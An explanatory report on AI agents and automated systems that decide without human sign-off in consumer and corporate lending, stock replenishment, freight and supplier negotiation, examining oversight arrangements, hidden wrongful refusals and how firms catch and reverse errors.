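# AI agents that decide without human sign-off in lending, supply chains and cybersecurity

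## What it means for an AI agent to decide without human sign-off

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out through other software. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to interpret and produce language. The other software, which engineers call tools, can look up a record, place an order or lock an account. Lenders, manufacturers and security teams automated many such decisions by simpler means long before language models existed, and agents now work alongside those older systems.

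Sign-off is a person's approval of a particular decision before it takes effect. A decision that takes effect without it is unreviewed, even if someone checks it the next day.

### Rules, scores and agents

A fixed rule is an instruction that a person writes in advance and that always gives the same result on the same facts. For example, a lender may refuse every applicant under 18, or a warehouse may reorder a part whenever stock falls below 500. Security teams combine such rules into scripted responses called playbooks. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, describe playbooks that block network addresses, isolate computers and revoke access with very little human input. They add that rigid rules often fail on attack patterns nobody foresaw.

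A scoring model uses statistics to turn data about a case into a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The number has no effect until someone attaches a consequence to it. According to the *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank supervisor, each bank chooses where scores enter its lending process and sets cut-offs to suit its own appetite for risk. Suppose a lender earns £600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £3,000 on one that defaults. It breaks even at a default probability of 600 / (600 + 3,000), about 17%, and a cautious lender will set its cut-off well below that. Fair4All Finance's *RM04 Lending Policy Credit Risk* (2024), a British guide, also treats deterministic rules, score-based rules and expert rules under separate headings.

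Agents are harder to define. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) notes that people apply the word to anything from a single prompt and response to a customer support system that works through many steps. An OECD working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, largely compares definitions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also finds no consensus, but its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) identifies common features. Agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

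*A Survey on Agent Workflow* (2025) distinguishes agents, in which the language model directs its own process and tool use, from workflows, in which it follows a path set in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as repeatedly gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. Many agents can also escalate, or hand a case to a person instead of deciding it, and *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) counts escalation among the parts of an agentic system.

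Products that vendors sell as "agentic" often combine all of these, so the label is a poor guide to which component made a decision. IMDA observes that most agentic systems inside companies mix deterministic rules with some autonomy. IFC's *Cracking the Credit Code*, from the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, describes a lending design in which language-processing software sorts an applicant's bank transactions into categories and fixed thresholds then determine eligibility. In a newer product, a language model might read payslips and pass an income figure to a scoring model, and a rule would then compare the score to a cut-off. The language model would not choose between approval and refusal, but a misread payslip could change the outcome.

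### Four arrangements between system and person

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent can have orders to ask before every step, while an agent with nothing but a calculator can run all day with nobody watching. The organisation that installs an agent can choose among four arrangements:

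- Recommendation: the system proposes, and a person decides and acts.
- Prior approval: the system prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves it.
- Later check: the system acts, and a person examines each decision afterwards.
- Occasional check: the system acts, and a person examines only a sample of decisions, or only those that draw a complaint.

One example of a recommendation comes from corporate lending. *The future is agentic*, an article by McKinsey, which advises banks on these systems, describes agents that draft a financial-risk analysis. A credit officer must review the draft, and edit it where needed, before it becomes final. McKinsey expects simpler, lower-risk cases to receive an instant decision.

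An AI agent decides without human sign-off when no person approved that particular decision before it took effect. Later or occasional checks do not count as sign-off, because they leave the decision unreviewed when it affects someone. When a credit committee approves a cut-off score, it approves a policy rather than each of the thousands of loans that follow from it.

It is less obvious whether an agent decides without sign-off when a human can veto its decision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the grading of automation to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces a later version, which includes a level where the human has a limited time to object before the computer proceeds. A decision that goes ahead because nobody objected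 in time is unreviewed, since nobody approved it.

Such scales grade a whole system, but one system can make some decisions with sign-off and others without it. IMDA describes an arrangement in which an agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. The same agent may then make a £50 payment without sign-off and a £50,000 payment with it. The phrase "human in the loop" does not show whether sign-off is required, since *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) applies it both to people who oversee a system's outputs and to people who weigh those outputs before acting. The test also does not measure how carefully anyone looked. Feng and colleagues worry about users who lose interest and approve whatever appears. Such approval still counts as sign-off, though experiments are needed to determine how useful it is.

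A scoring system that approves a loan because the score clears a cut-off is deciding without human sign-off, even if it doesn't use a language model. Much of the evidence on unreviewed decisions comes from automated scoring because it has the longest record. It needs its own label because a scoring model returns the same number for the same data, while an agent may take different steps on a second attempt.

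### Three ordinary decisions

Suppose a woman applies online for a personal loan of £5,000. Software does the underwriting, which is the same FDIC manual's term for judging whether an applicant is creditworthy and should have the loan. The lender's system collects her form, her file at a credit reference agency and, with her permission, her recent bank transactions. Fixed rules run first and would reject her if she were under 18. A language model reads her payslips and reports a monthly income of £2,400. A scoring model uses that figure and the rest of her data to estimate a 5% probability of default. The lender has set the system to approve below 6%, refuse above 10% and escalate anything in between. The system approves the loan, she accepts the agreement, and the money leaves the lender's account within the hour.

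Now suppose that she has two jobs and the language model missed the second payslip. Given an income of £1,400, the scoring model might have returned 11%, and she would have been refused. The scoring model would have scored the data correctly, but the result would have been wrong for her because the data left out part of her income.

A washing machine factory expects motors on Thursday, but the carrier's tracking feed shows that the container will arrive nine days late. IBM's *AI agents in the supply chain* promotes software that combines company records, sensor readings and shipment data, and can either recommend a response or execute it. An agent of this kind finds enough motors in stock for four days after Thursday, which leaves a five-day gap. It compares air freight, a transfer from another plant and a more expensive second supplier, and chooses to buy 600 motors from the second supplier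 for £18,000. That is below the agent's hard limit of £20,000, which the purchasing system enforces outside the model so that the agent cannot exceed it. The agent sends the order, and the factory has a contract once the supplier accepts.

A fixed reorder rule would have done nothing until stock fell to its threshold, and by then the second supplier might have been too slow. But the agent's advantage depends on the stock figure being right. IMDA uses nearly the same example to show how an error spreads. In its version, a language model invents an inventory figure at the start, which leads to orders in later steps that are far too large or too small.

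An employee in a finance department signs in from Leeds at 9.00, and at 9.20 someone signs in to her account from Singapore. An alert reaches the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. *Agentic SOC explained*, a page by the security vendor Vectra AI, describes what an agent does next. The agent adds context about the person and the device, forms a hypothesis, gathers evidence, revises the hypothesis if necessary, reaches a verdict and acts. In this case, it hypothesises that the password was stolen. It finds that the second login came from an unfamiliar device and that someone has since set the mailbox to forward messages to an outside address, so it ends every open session and disables the account. Security teams call this containment, which means stopping an attack from spreading.

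According to Vectra AI, at most levels of autonomy a person reviews the case after the system reaches a verdict and before it acts. A lockout without that review is a decision made without human sign-off. A playbook could also have disabled the account based on the two locations alone, but it would have done the same to an employee whose laptop routed its traffic through Singapore. That would be a false positive, a harmless case that the system treats as harmful.

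### How the three decisions differ

| | Personal loan | Replacement order | Suspicious login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Hours or days | Hours or days, until stock runs short | Minutes |
| Can the act be undone? | A refusal can, if someone reopens it; a loan hardly can, once the borrower has spent it | Cheaply until the supplier accepts the order, at a price afterwards | A lockout can, within moments; the lost working time cannot |
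| Who bears the error? | The applicant, if the refusal was wrong; lender and borrower, if the approval was | The buying firm, and at times its suppliers and customers | The employee and her team, or everyone whose data an intruder reaches |
| Does the error show itself? | A wrong refusal seldom does; a wrong approval may, months later | Usually within weeks, as surplus stock or an idle line | A wrong lockout does at once; a missed intruder may not |

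Speed is the usual reason for skipping human sign-off, and it matters most in the login case. Mohsin and colleagues report that attacks often move faster than people can respond. They also cite estimates of the share of SOC alerts that are false positives, up to 80% in one place and up to 99% in another. At rates like those, a system that acted to contain every alert would mostly lock out legitimate users. A loan applicant can generally wait a few hours, and lenders hurry because of cost and competition.

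An action can be hard to undo even when the software has a way to reverse it. IMDA points out that a change to a record becomes hard to reverse once it creates obligations downstream, such as a contract or a sale, as happened when the motor supplier accepted the order. Waiting can also have irreversible effects. If the agent leaves the finance account open for ten minutes while it asks an analyst, and the intruder copies the payroll file in that time, no later decision can undo the theft.

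Hidden errors are the most awkward of the four properties because they distort what an organisation believes about its own system. A lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A default also proves little about a single approval, because one in twenty borrowers defaults even when the model correctly rates their risk of default at 5%. Missed intrusions can also stay hidden for a long time. Mohsin and colleagues cite IBM research in which organisations took an average of 204 days to identify a breach.

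Checking decisions only when someone complains works far better for some decisions than for others. A locked-out employee calls the help desk within minutes and knows what has gone wrong. A refused loan applicant may think the lender judged her fairly, because she cannot see that the system overlooked a payslip. A lender can therefore learn very little about its refusals from a low number of complaints.

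### Accountability and error handling

Being accountable for a decision means owing an explanation, a repair and payment for the loss when it goes wrong, and different people may owe each of these. After a mistaken lockout, the SOC can explain what happened, the help desk restores the account, and the employee's department bears the loss of a morning's work. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It concedes that responsibility can become unclear when one company develops the model, another builds the agent and others supply its tools.

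Explaining a decision requires an audit trail, a record from which someone can reconstruct the decision and its grounds. For a fixed rule, the trail needs only the rule and the facts. For a scoring model, it needs the inputs, the model version, the score and the cut-off in force that day. An agent needs a longer trail that includes the documents it read, each tool it used and each result that came back, because running the agent again may not reproduce what it did. Reviewers can also read the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out, but a plausible rationale does not prove what produced the action.

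Error handling covers how an organisation prevents, notices and reverses mistakes. Hard limits and escalation help prevent them, and IMDA advises companies to require a person's approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also prefers blocking an agent's access to a forbidden tool to giving the agent written instructions not to use it. Organisations notice mistakes through later or occasional checks, monitoring, and appeals from the people affected. To reverse a mistake, a person first overrides the system's decision by replacing it with another. An override changes only the decision, so if someone cancels an order for motors after the lorry has left, the lorry must be recalled separately.

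In the case of the missed payslip, the lender could prevent the mistake by comparing the reported income with the salaries paid into the applicant's bank account and escalating the application whenever the two disagree. Few of the people affected will appeal, so an underwriter would have to reread a sample of refusals to notice the mistake. Reopening her application corrects only her case. The software has probably made the same mistake with other applicants who have two employers, so the lender also has to search its records for them.

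## Lenders that approve loans automatically

Some lenders now grant and pay out most of their loans without an employee approving them. Most public information about these systems comes from the lenders' own filings, press releases and interviews, and from companies that sell software to banks. It includes much more detail on the loans that were made than on the applicants who did not get a loan.

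### MYbank's small-business loans

MYbank is a Chinese online bank that opened in 2015 and belongs to the same group as the payment service Alipay. It lends to small firms, street vendors and farmers. In a press release, MYbank (2020) described its "310 model", in which a business owner applies by phone in under three minutes and the system approves the loan in under one second, with no human intervention. The borrower puts up no collateral. CKGSB's *Banking on Data*, a business-school account, traces the system to transaction data from e-commerce platforms. Since 2017 the bank has also reached shops and restaurants that take payment by QR code.

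The loans are small. By June 2020 MYbank and its partners had served 29 million businesses, with an average loan of RMB 36,000 (about $5,000), according to The Paypers' *MYbank unveils five year plan to reach more SMEs across China*. The Asian Banker's *The adoption of AI in banking is irreversible* gives an average of RMB 4,500 for the customers with the least access to banks. Fintech News Singapore reports that in Chinese lending generally, loans between RMB 500,000 and RMB 2 million still depend on staff who investigate the business offline. That suggests automatic approval mostly stops below RMB 500,000.

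Lenders would struggle to afford human sign-off on the smallest loans. Singapore Management University's *Online banking has delivered financial inclusivity and profits* puts the cost of processing a very small business loan at about RMB 2,000 for a traditional bank and RMB 2.30 for MYbank, which charged interest of 6% to 14%. A year's interest at 14% on RMB 4,500 is RMB 630, less than a third of the traditional bank's processing cost. People borrowing such small amounts would probably get no loan if an employee had to approve each one. About 80% of MYbank's customers had never had a business loan from a bank before.

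For the larger loans, MYbank has built an AI credit assistant that analyzes research reports, phone calls and video of a firm's premises. In one case, it confirmed that an electronics company in Zhejiang held 27 patents, checked its production facilities and contracts by video, and recommended a credit line of RMB 1.5 million. Credit officers still make their own decisions. Over five months, the assistant's agreement with those officers rose from 39% to 90%, which Fintech News Singapore interprets as a sign of growing reliability. But agreement would also rise if the officers had started to follow the assistant, and five months is too short to see which borrowers repay.

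MYbank's disclosures about errors concern loans that went bad. The Paypers' *MYbank launches Star Plan to support financial institutions* put its non-performing loans, where borrowers have fallen seriously behind, at around 1% of its small-business lending in 2018. In 2020 the bank said that 98% of the small businesses it supported were repaying on time despite the pandemic. *2026 年民营银行行业分析* (2026), by the rating agency Lianhe (联合资信), found that China's 19 privately owned banks, including MYbank, still had a higher bad-loan ratio in 2025 than commercial banks as a whole. That ratio is for the group, and it may reflect riskier customers as much as worse decisions. MYbank itself remains large and profitable, with assets of RMB 483.6 billion in mid-2025 and a net profit of RMB 2.05 billion for the half-year, according to 张 and 李 (2025) in *民营银行竞渡*.

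### Upstart's 91%

Upstart is an American company whose models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions. In its filing for the second quarter of 2026, it reported that 91% of loans were fully automated, down from 92% a year earlier. It put the share at more than 90% when it announced a record 574,089 loans for the third quarter (Upstart, 2026). Most of the loans are modest, and the second-quarter totals give an average of about $7,600.

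Upstart calculates this share by dividing the number of loans that required no human involvement on its side by the number of all loans made. If 10,000 people ask for a rate, 2,000 of them get a loan, and Upstart's staff play no part in 1,820 of those loans, Upstart reports 91%. The calculation leaves out the other 8,000 people, whether or not anyone looked at their applications. The numbers in this example are invented, but about 20% of inquiries did become loans in the second quarter of 2026. The other 80% include people whom the model refused and people who turned down an offer.

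Upstart counts a personal loan as fully automated only if no employee is involved from the first inquiry to the payment of the money. If an employee has to check an identity document, the loan doesn't count toward the 91%, even if the model alone judged the borrower's credit. Car loans and home equity lines of credit, which let people borrow against their house, count as automated once the system has approved them. For these loans, local rules and outside parties require a person to act before the money goes out.

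Home loans are sent to human reviewers much more often than personal loans are. In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), co-founder Paul Gu said that the company automatically approved under 1% of home loans in June 2025 and about 20% in October. He also said that Upstart had begun to use AI that handles images and text in place of human document reviewers.

Upstart's filing also shows where approved loans have done worse than the models predicted. The company groups personal loans by the quarter in which it made them and compares each group's expected return with its target. It expects five of the twelve groups from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 to fall short: the first four and the one from the final quarter of 2024. Together, the twelve should still return about the target of 10.8% a year. A shortfall does not prove any particular approval was wrong,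 because the economy also affects repayment.

Other firms bear most of the losses from wrong approvals. In the first half of 2026, institutional investors bought 61% of the loans made through Upstart, by value, banks and credit unions kept or bought 31%, and Upstart held 8%. Upstart also invests alongside some of those buyers, so it shares part of their losses. When an applicant is wrongly refused, the applicant doesn't get the loan and Upstart doesn't earn a fee.

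### When Upstart's model cut approvals

In the third quarter of 2025, Upstart's model became stricter as demand grew. The company received more than 2 million applications, over 30% more than in the previous quarter. Its conversion rate, the share of inquiries that end in a loan, fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. Gu said the drop was predominantly due to the model's stricter standards and came mainly from fewer approvals. Applicants with the strongest credit still received offers, at somewhat higher interest rates, while those turned down had weaker credit.

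The model was responding to signs of trouble in the wider economy. Upstart (2026) explains that it regularly recalibrates its underwriting to its latest estimate of economic conditions and publishes a simplified version of that estimate as the Upstart Macro Index. A value of 1.0 represents a normal economy, and 1.5 means the economy is adding about 50% to expected credit losses. The index rose by almost 0.2 during the episode and then subsided.

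A simplified example shows how such a rise changes a decision. Suppose an applicant would have a 6% chance of default in a normal economy, and the lender refuses anyone above 8%. At an index of 1.3, her estimated risk is 7.8% and she gets the loan. If the index rises to 1.5, her estimated risk becomes 9% and the lender refuses her, although her own finances haven't changed. The rise affects every applicant near the cut-off at the same time, which would rarely happen if hundreds of underwriters each formed their own view of the economy.

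Upstart made 428,056 loans that quarter. If its conversion rate had stayed at 23.9%, the same number of inquiries would have produced about 497,000 loans, roughly 69,000 more. This difference is only a rough measure of the model's effect, because Upstart's marketing had also brought in people who were less likely to qualify, and some applicants will have turned down a more expensive offer. It is also not a count of mistakes, since some of those additional borrowers would have defaulted.

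The company's leaders gave several accounts of whether the model had erred. In the results announcement, Upstart (2025) quoted chief executive Dave Girouard saying the platform was "performing exactly as designed". On the call with analysts, he said the model was "maybe overreacting", though he preferred that to underreacting. An analyst then asked whether it had produced a false negative, meaning it had judged borrowers to be riskier than they were. Girouard replied, "we don't know false negatives." Gu later said that, with hindsight, one could call it a bit of a false negative.

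Gu also gave a technical reason. Upstart estimates the state of the economy from its own borrowers, who are a small sample of the population. More of them may miss payments in a given month by chance, and the model can wrongly register this as a downturn. He said a new calibration method should remove about half of the unwanted month-to-month swings.

As a matter of policy, nobody at Upstart overrode the model during the episode. "We don't overrule the model," Girouard told the analysts. The company's remedy was to change the model's future behavior. That helps later applicants, but it helps someone refused in August only if she applies again or the company reopens her case.

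Outsiders could see the episode because Upstart published its conversion rate. The company has since changed the definition, which lowers the figure for the second quarter of 2025 from 23.9% to 21.0%. It plans to stop reporting the rate in 2027, saying that it no longer reflects how the business performs. The macro index, which stood at 1.53 on 3 November 2026, will still show when the model has become stricter, but not how many people end up without a loan.

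### Liv and MNT-Halan

Liv is the digital-only bank of Emirates NBD in the United Arab Emirates. In Arabian Business' *‘Agentic AI’ takes over credit sanctions role*, Siobhan Byron, an executive at the London banking software company Finastra, says that Liv grants personal loans of up to AED 200,000 (about $54,000) with "zero human touch". She says an AI agent takes in credit bureau scores, salary payments and signals from the customer's behaviour, then approves or declines the application, records the loan in the bank's main system and sends the money to the customer.

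Her description covers refusals as well as approvals, unlike Upstart's 91% figure, and gives a firm limit on the loan amount. But she does not say whether Liv refers doubtful applications to an employee, and the article contains no figures for defaults, refusals or complaints. The response time of under three seconds is a service-level agreement, a promised standard of performance, and Byron does not say how often the system meets it. A supplier has an interest in presenting such systems as established, and Arabian Business quotes nobody from Emirates NBD in support.

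MNT-Halan is an Egyptian financial technology company that lends to people with no formal credit history. Its co-founder and technology chief, Ahmed Mohsen, described its system in a World Economic Forum article, which PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* summarises. The company has automated more than half of its loan approvals. Its scoring model uses records of payments, savings and online purchases from the company's own app. The model approves 60% of users whom lenders previously could not score.

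This is weaker evidence than Upstart's filing, because the summary gives no maximum loan and does not explain which cases go to staff. "More than half" refers only to approvals, so it is unclear whether employees review every application before it is refused or the system refuses some on its own. The 60% approval rate shows that the company is reaching new borrowers, but PYMNTS reports no repayment data, which would be needed to judge whether the company chose them well.

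### Corporate loans at Deutsche Bank and DBS

Loans to companies are larger and the files are longer, so banks have mostly used AI there to speed up preparation. Deutsche Bank may have gone further. Its technology chief, Marie-Jeanne Deverdun, told Reuters in October 2026 that AI had cut the time needed to decide on some loans to smaller companies from weeks to minutes. The system went live in the summer. For multinational corporations, some decisions now take weeks instead of months.

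Deutsche Bank's system cannot count as a documented case of lending without sign-off, because Reuters does not report whether an employee still approves each of the faster loans. If software gathers the documents and writes the analysis, a credit officer could read a short summary and sign within minutes. The bank could equally have let the system approve simple cases by itself. Deverdun said that smaller companies suit the process because their legal structures are less complicated, but she gave no loan limit or error figures. She also described ADA, an internal platform on which the bank monitors and controls its AI agents, though this is not the same as an employee approving each loan.

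DBS, a bank in Singapore, is clearer that its bankers keep full responsibility for the final decision on a loan. Crowdfund Insider's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI Tools to 1,500 Bankers* (2026) describes agents that can carry out more than 70 tasks for the bank's relationship managers and credit risk managers. The agents collect material from annual reports, industry research and the bank's own records, then draft a credit memo, which sets out the case for or against a loan. Staff can ask for more research and rewrite the draft.

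DBS expects to save at least 30% of the time this work takes. Relationship managers have spent up to 40% of their working hours on it, so the saving could reach about an eighth of their week. That is a smaller gain than Deutsche Bank reports, as one would expect if people still read and finish every memo. The 30% figure is a target, and the article gives no count of mistakes in the drafts.

China Merchants Bank has used AI to speed up its credit services considerably, and employees still review some of the output. The Asian Banker's *Deutsche Bank plans 15-to-two core overhaul as banks quantify AI gains* reports that AI cut the bank's average credit-service time for small and medium-sized firms from 36 hours to 2.72 hours. The AI can also write about 90% of some due-diligence reports. In the related task of monitoring existing loans, employees adopted 68% of the AI's findings. The bank does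 not say how many of the rest were wrong.

### Whether a language model decides

None of these accounts documents a language model that grants or refuses credit by itself. Upstart's underwriting models are scoring models that learn from a record of 98 million repayments to estimate risk. MYbank's 310 system works from business data. The bank's newer assistant can interpret calls and video, but it only recommends a credit line. The agents at DBS write drafts for bankers.

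Liv comes closest as described, because Byron calls its system an AI agent and says that it approves or declines loans. But a scoring model and a few fixed rules could handle the inputs she lists, and she does not mention a language model. Another near case is MAYA, an AI agent for American mortgages from the software company Tavant. PYMNTS describes how an estate agent can prompt MAYA to produce a pre-approval letter for a particular buyer and amount. Such a letter normally shows a seller that a lender is willing in principle, but the lender still has to make the loan. The article does not say which component determines whether the buyer qualifies.

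The State Bank of India used AI in underwriting almost ₹1 trillion of loans to small businesses, according to Outlook Business' *SBI uses AI to underwrite nearly 1 lakh cr in MSME loans*. A bank executive said that this spared relationship managers much of the work of collecting data and doing preliminary analysis, which sounds more like assistance than automatic approval. The article also says that the bank uses language models to read and verify cheques of up to ₹10,000, about a quarter of its cheque volume, with almost no human involvement.

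A lender elsewhere may already let a language model decide on loans without disclosing it. Even if none does, a language model can affect the decision indirectly, as in the missed payslip case.

### Why wrongful refusals stay hidden

Girouard's remark that Upstart does not know its false negatives would be true of almost any lender, because a lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid.

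In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, a lender approves 700 and refuses 300. Of the 700 borrowers, 665 repay and 35 default, so the lender reports a default rate of 5%. In this example, 200 of the 300 refused applicants would also have repaid.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Refused | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| All applicants | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

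The lender refused 200 of the 865 applicants who would have repaid, or 23%. These 200 people made up two-thirds of its refusals, but none of them appears in the default figures. If all 300 refused applicants had been certain to default, the lender would still have reported 35 defaults among 700 loans, so its 5% default rate doesn't measure how well it chose whom to refuse.

The gap carries over into the next version of the model, because developers train scoring models on past loans and these 300 applicants left no repayment record. If many of the 200 had two jobs and the software kept missing the second payslip, few such people would enter the training data with their true income, and the new model would have little chance to learn that they repay. The lender could retrain for years, see a steady 5% default rate, and take it as proof that the system works.

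Refusing an applicant who would have repaid can be the right decision on the evidence available. In the earlier example, a lender earns £600 on a repaid loan and loses £3,000 on a default. Approving all 300 applicants would have earned it £120,000 from the 200 good borrowers and lost it £300,000 on the other 100. If the lender could not tell the two groups apart, refusing them all saved it £180,000, and a careful underwriter with the same information would have refused them too. The missed payslip was an error because the correct income was in the file. Someone who rereads the application can find that error without knowing whether the applicant would have repaid.

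To learn about repayment itself, a lender needs evidence from outside its normal approvals. It can check credit records to see whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and kept up their payments, although those loans may have differed in size or interest rate. It can also approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would usually refuse. If the lender in the example did this for 30 of the 300, it could expect about 20 to repay and 10 to default, at a net cost of £18,000. This would give it a first estimate of how many good borrowers it was refusing.

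Lenders have a stronger incentive to correct errors that cause visible losses than to correct mistaken refusals. Upstart attributes the recovery in its returns since 2024 partly to more conservative underwriting. Greater caution can prevent defaults that investors would have noticed, but it can also add mistaken refusals, which don't appear in anyone's accounts.

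## Supply chains where agents order, price and negotiate

Companies use AI agents to decide how much stock to buy, how to move goods, and what terms to agree with suppliers. Those that use them for freight and negotiation report large volumes and savings but hardly any mistakes. The fullest accounts of mistakes come from a few small shops that an AI developer and a testing company ran as experiments.

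### Replenishing stock

A replenishment system reads the stock on hand, the orders on their way, the sales forecast and the lead time (the wait between order and delivery). It can change how much the firm orders and when. The stock level that triggers an order is usually expected daily sales multiplied by the lead time, plus a reserve. If a shop sells 40 kettles a day, waits 10 days for a delivery and keeps 100 in reserve, it reorders when its stock falls to 40 × 10 + 100 = 500.

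If the lead time grows to 15 days, the shop needs to reorder when stock falls to 700. Under a fixed rule, it would still wait until stock fell to 500, and it would sell out two and a half days before the delivery came. An agent could read the supplier's email about the delay and raise the threshold. It could also misread 15 days as 50, raise the threshold to 2,100 and buy far too many kettles. A limit of 1,000 kettles per order would not contain that mistake if the agent could order again the next morning, so the firm also needs a limit on the total.

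According to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Turns Supply Planning Into a Continuous, Autonomous System*, the Inventory Ops Agent from the software company Blue Yonder finds mismatches between supply and demand, identifies their causes and proposes corrections within minutes. It does not place orders. Procter & Gamble has a system that simulates delays across its supply network and can reroute goods in advance, but PYMNTS does not say whether a planner approves each change.

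*After AI agent pilots underperformed*, a trade-journal article (Torres Arpi Acero, 2026), reports that early pilots of supply-chain agents at some firms had no measurable effect on operations or profit. Supply-chain managers responded by paying more attention to data quality and to who may make each decision, and by giving agents limited autonomy instead of trying to automate the whole process.

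A firm can easily run a pilot without settling who makes which decisions. Suppose an agent finds that a plant will run short of a part and proposes a transfer from another plant. If nobody has decided whether the agent may make the transfer on its own, the proposal joins a planner's queue, and she has to investigate the shortage herself before approving it. The firm then has more proposals to read and responds no faster than before.

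### Arranging freight

C.H. Robinson, an American freight broker, matches companies that need to ship goods with carriers and handles about 37 million shipments a year. Its AI agents read customers' requests, carriers' updates and shipping documents. They can quote prices, choose a type of transport and decide what to do when a truck fails to collect its load.

In FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere*, the company's technology chief explains that the quoting agent gets prices from a separate pricing engine and sends them to the customer. If the agent misreads the request, the engine can return a sound price for the wrong shipment, just as a scoring model can correctly score a misread payslip. Another agent processes orders and decides whether goods should have their own truck or share one.

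C.H. Robinson's finance chief, Damon Lee, said in FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?* that a quote now takes 32 seconds, compared with 17 to 20 minutes when an employee prepared it. The company's North American trucking division receives about 600,000 requests a year and used to answer 60% to 65% of them. It now answers them all, or roughly 210,000 to 240,000 more a year.

Lee also described an agent that adjusts the company's pricing strategy. The company sets a strategy at 8 a.m., and by 8:05 the agent is testing whether it brings in the expected volume and profit margin. If not, the agent changes the strategy two minutes later, and it may make hundreds of changes a day. Previously, a strategy could run for 30 or even 90 days without adjustment. Nobody could approve hundreds of changes a day, so managers presumably control the agent through the targets they give it. Lee did not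 say how far it can move a price.

Other agents decide what happens to individual shipments after a missed pickup. In less-than-truckload freight, one truck carries goods from up to 20 shippers, so one missed pickup can delay many others. C.H. Robinson said in January 2026 that one agent phones carriers to find out what happened and another decides what to do next. The two agents can handle 100 calls and 100 decisions at once. Employees used to do this work. When they could not find out where a shipment was, they had to order another truck, and often the goods were gone or still not ready when it arrived.

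The company says unnecessary return trips have fallen by 42%, which suggests the agents often choose better than the old process did. It has also automated 95% of its checks on missed pickups, but that figure doesn't show how often the agents choose the wrong next step.

Shipments by sea and air involve more choices. In October 2026, C.H. Robinson announced that agents had delivered over 80,000 quotes for these shipments to more than 3,600 customers. To price a shipment from Shanghai, one agent works out which of two ports the customer means, while another checks the changing fees at 43 terminals. An agent also chooses which centre will combine small consignments that need to travel together. For customs paperwork, agents sort documents and extract data, but the company's human customs brokers keep the critical validation and compliance steps.

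C.H. Robinson's broadest claim concerns customers that hand over their whole shipping operation. Jordan Kass, who runs the division that serves them, said in FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s next AI step* that the company's Lean AI Planner software handles 92% of their shipments autonomously. Air Freight News reports that the figure covers every stage from creating the order, through choosing the carrier and route, to paying the carrier. Unlike Upstart, C.H. Robinson does not explain what would disqualify a shipment from the count, so the 92% might include shipments where an employee approved a change of route.

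The company's marketing adds to the uncertainty. *Smarter, faster, better with every shipment*, a page on its website, promises both improvement "without depending on human intervention" and "human-in-the-loop oversight". It also lists "92% improved outcomes through autonomous orchestration" among customers' results. That figure appears to be the share of shipments the software handles, presented as a measure of how well it handles them.

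C.H. Robinson's counts of the tasks its AI agents perform have become less precise. In 2025, the company reported more than 3 million shipping tasks, and an executive said in Transport Topics' *C.H. Robinson Expands AI Agents Across Shipment Life Cycle* that price quotes and orders each numbered 1 million or more. Its May 2026 slides give only "millions" of tasks and "hundreds" of agents (C.H. Robinson, 2026). The company had counted just over 30 agents in January, so part of the increase in agents may come from a new way of counting.

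C.H. Robinson's best evidence on results is an internal analysis of truckload shipments between January 2024 and January 2026. Shipments whose orders and appointments AI handled reached the market 11% faster on average, with a 7% improvement in on-time pickups (C.H. Robinson, 2026). This association doesn't establish that the agents caused the improvement, because the agents' shipments would have gone faster anyway if the agents received the routine ones and employees kept the awkward ones. Randomly assigning similar shipments to agents or employees would test whether the agents made the difference.

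### Negotiating with suppliers

Pactum sells agents that negotiate with a buyer's suppliers by chat. The agents base their proposals on each supplier's circumstances and can change terms such as the price or the payment deadline. Pactum's *Capture savings* describes agents that settle terms within limits the buyer sets. A buyer might let the agent offer payment in 30 days instead of 60 for a discount of at least 2%. The agent could accept 2.5% by itself but would have to refuse 1.5% or refer it to a person.

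Most of these suppliers are small. Fortune (2021) explained that large companies have a "long tail" of contracts that are each too small to justify a negotiator's time but add up to a lot of money. Procurement Magazine (2026) accepts that strategic suppliers and major contracts still need human judgement, but argues that most other suppliers never get a negotiation at all. As with MYbank's smallest loans, often nobody would make these decisions if they weren't automated.

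Pactum's best-known customer is Walmart. The packaging company Packative, citing a Harvard Business Review article, reports that Walmart hoped to reach agreement with 20% of the 89 suppliers in a three-month pilot and did so with 64%, or 57 of them. Walmart then extended the system to more than 2,000 suppliers in the United States, Chile and South Africa, and 68% agreed. The average negotiation took 11 days, saved Walmart about 3% and gave it 35 more days to pay. Pactum's co-founder had told Fortune in 2021 that each deal improved profitability by 2.8% to 6.8%, so the later average of about 3% is near the bottom of his range.

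Much of the buyer's saving is a cost to the supplier. A firm that sells Walmart $100,000 of goods a year would lose $3,000 a year from a 3% price cut. If Walmart also took 35 more days to pay, it would owe the firm about $9,600 more at any given time ($100,000 × 35 / 365), and borrowing that amount at 8% would cost the firm about $770 a year. The supplier may get something in return, such as a longer contract.

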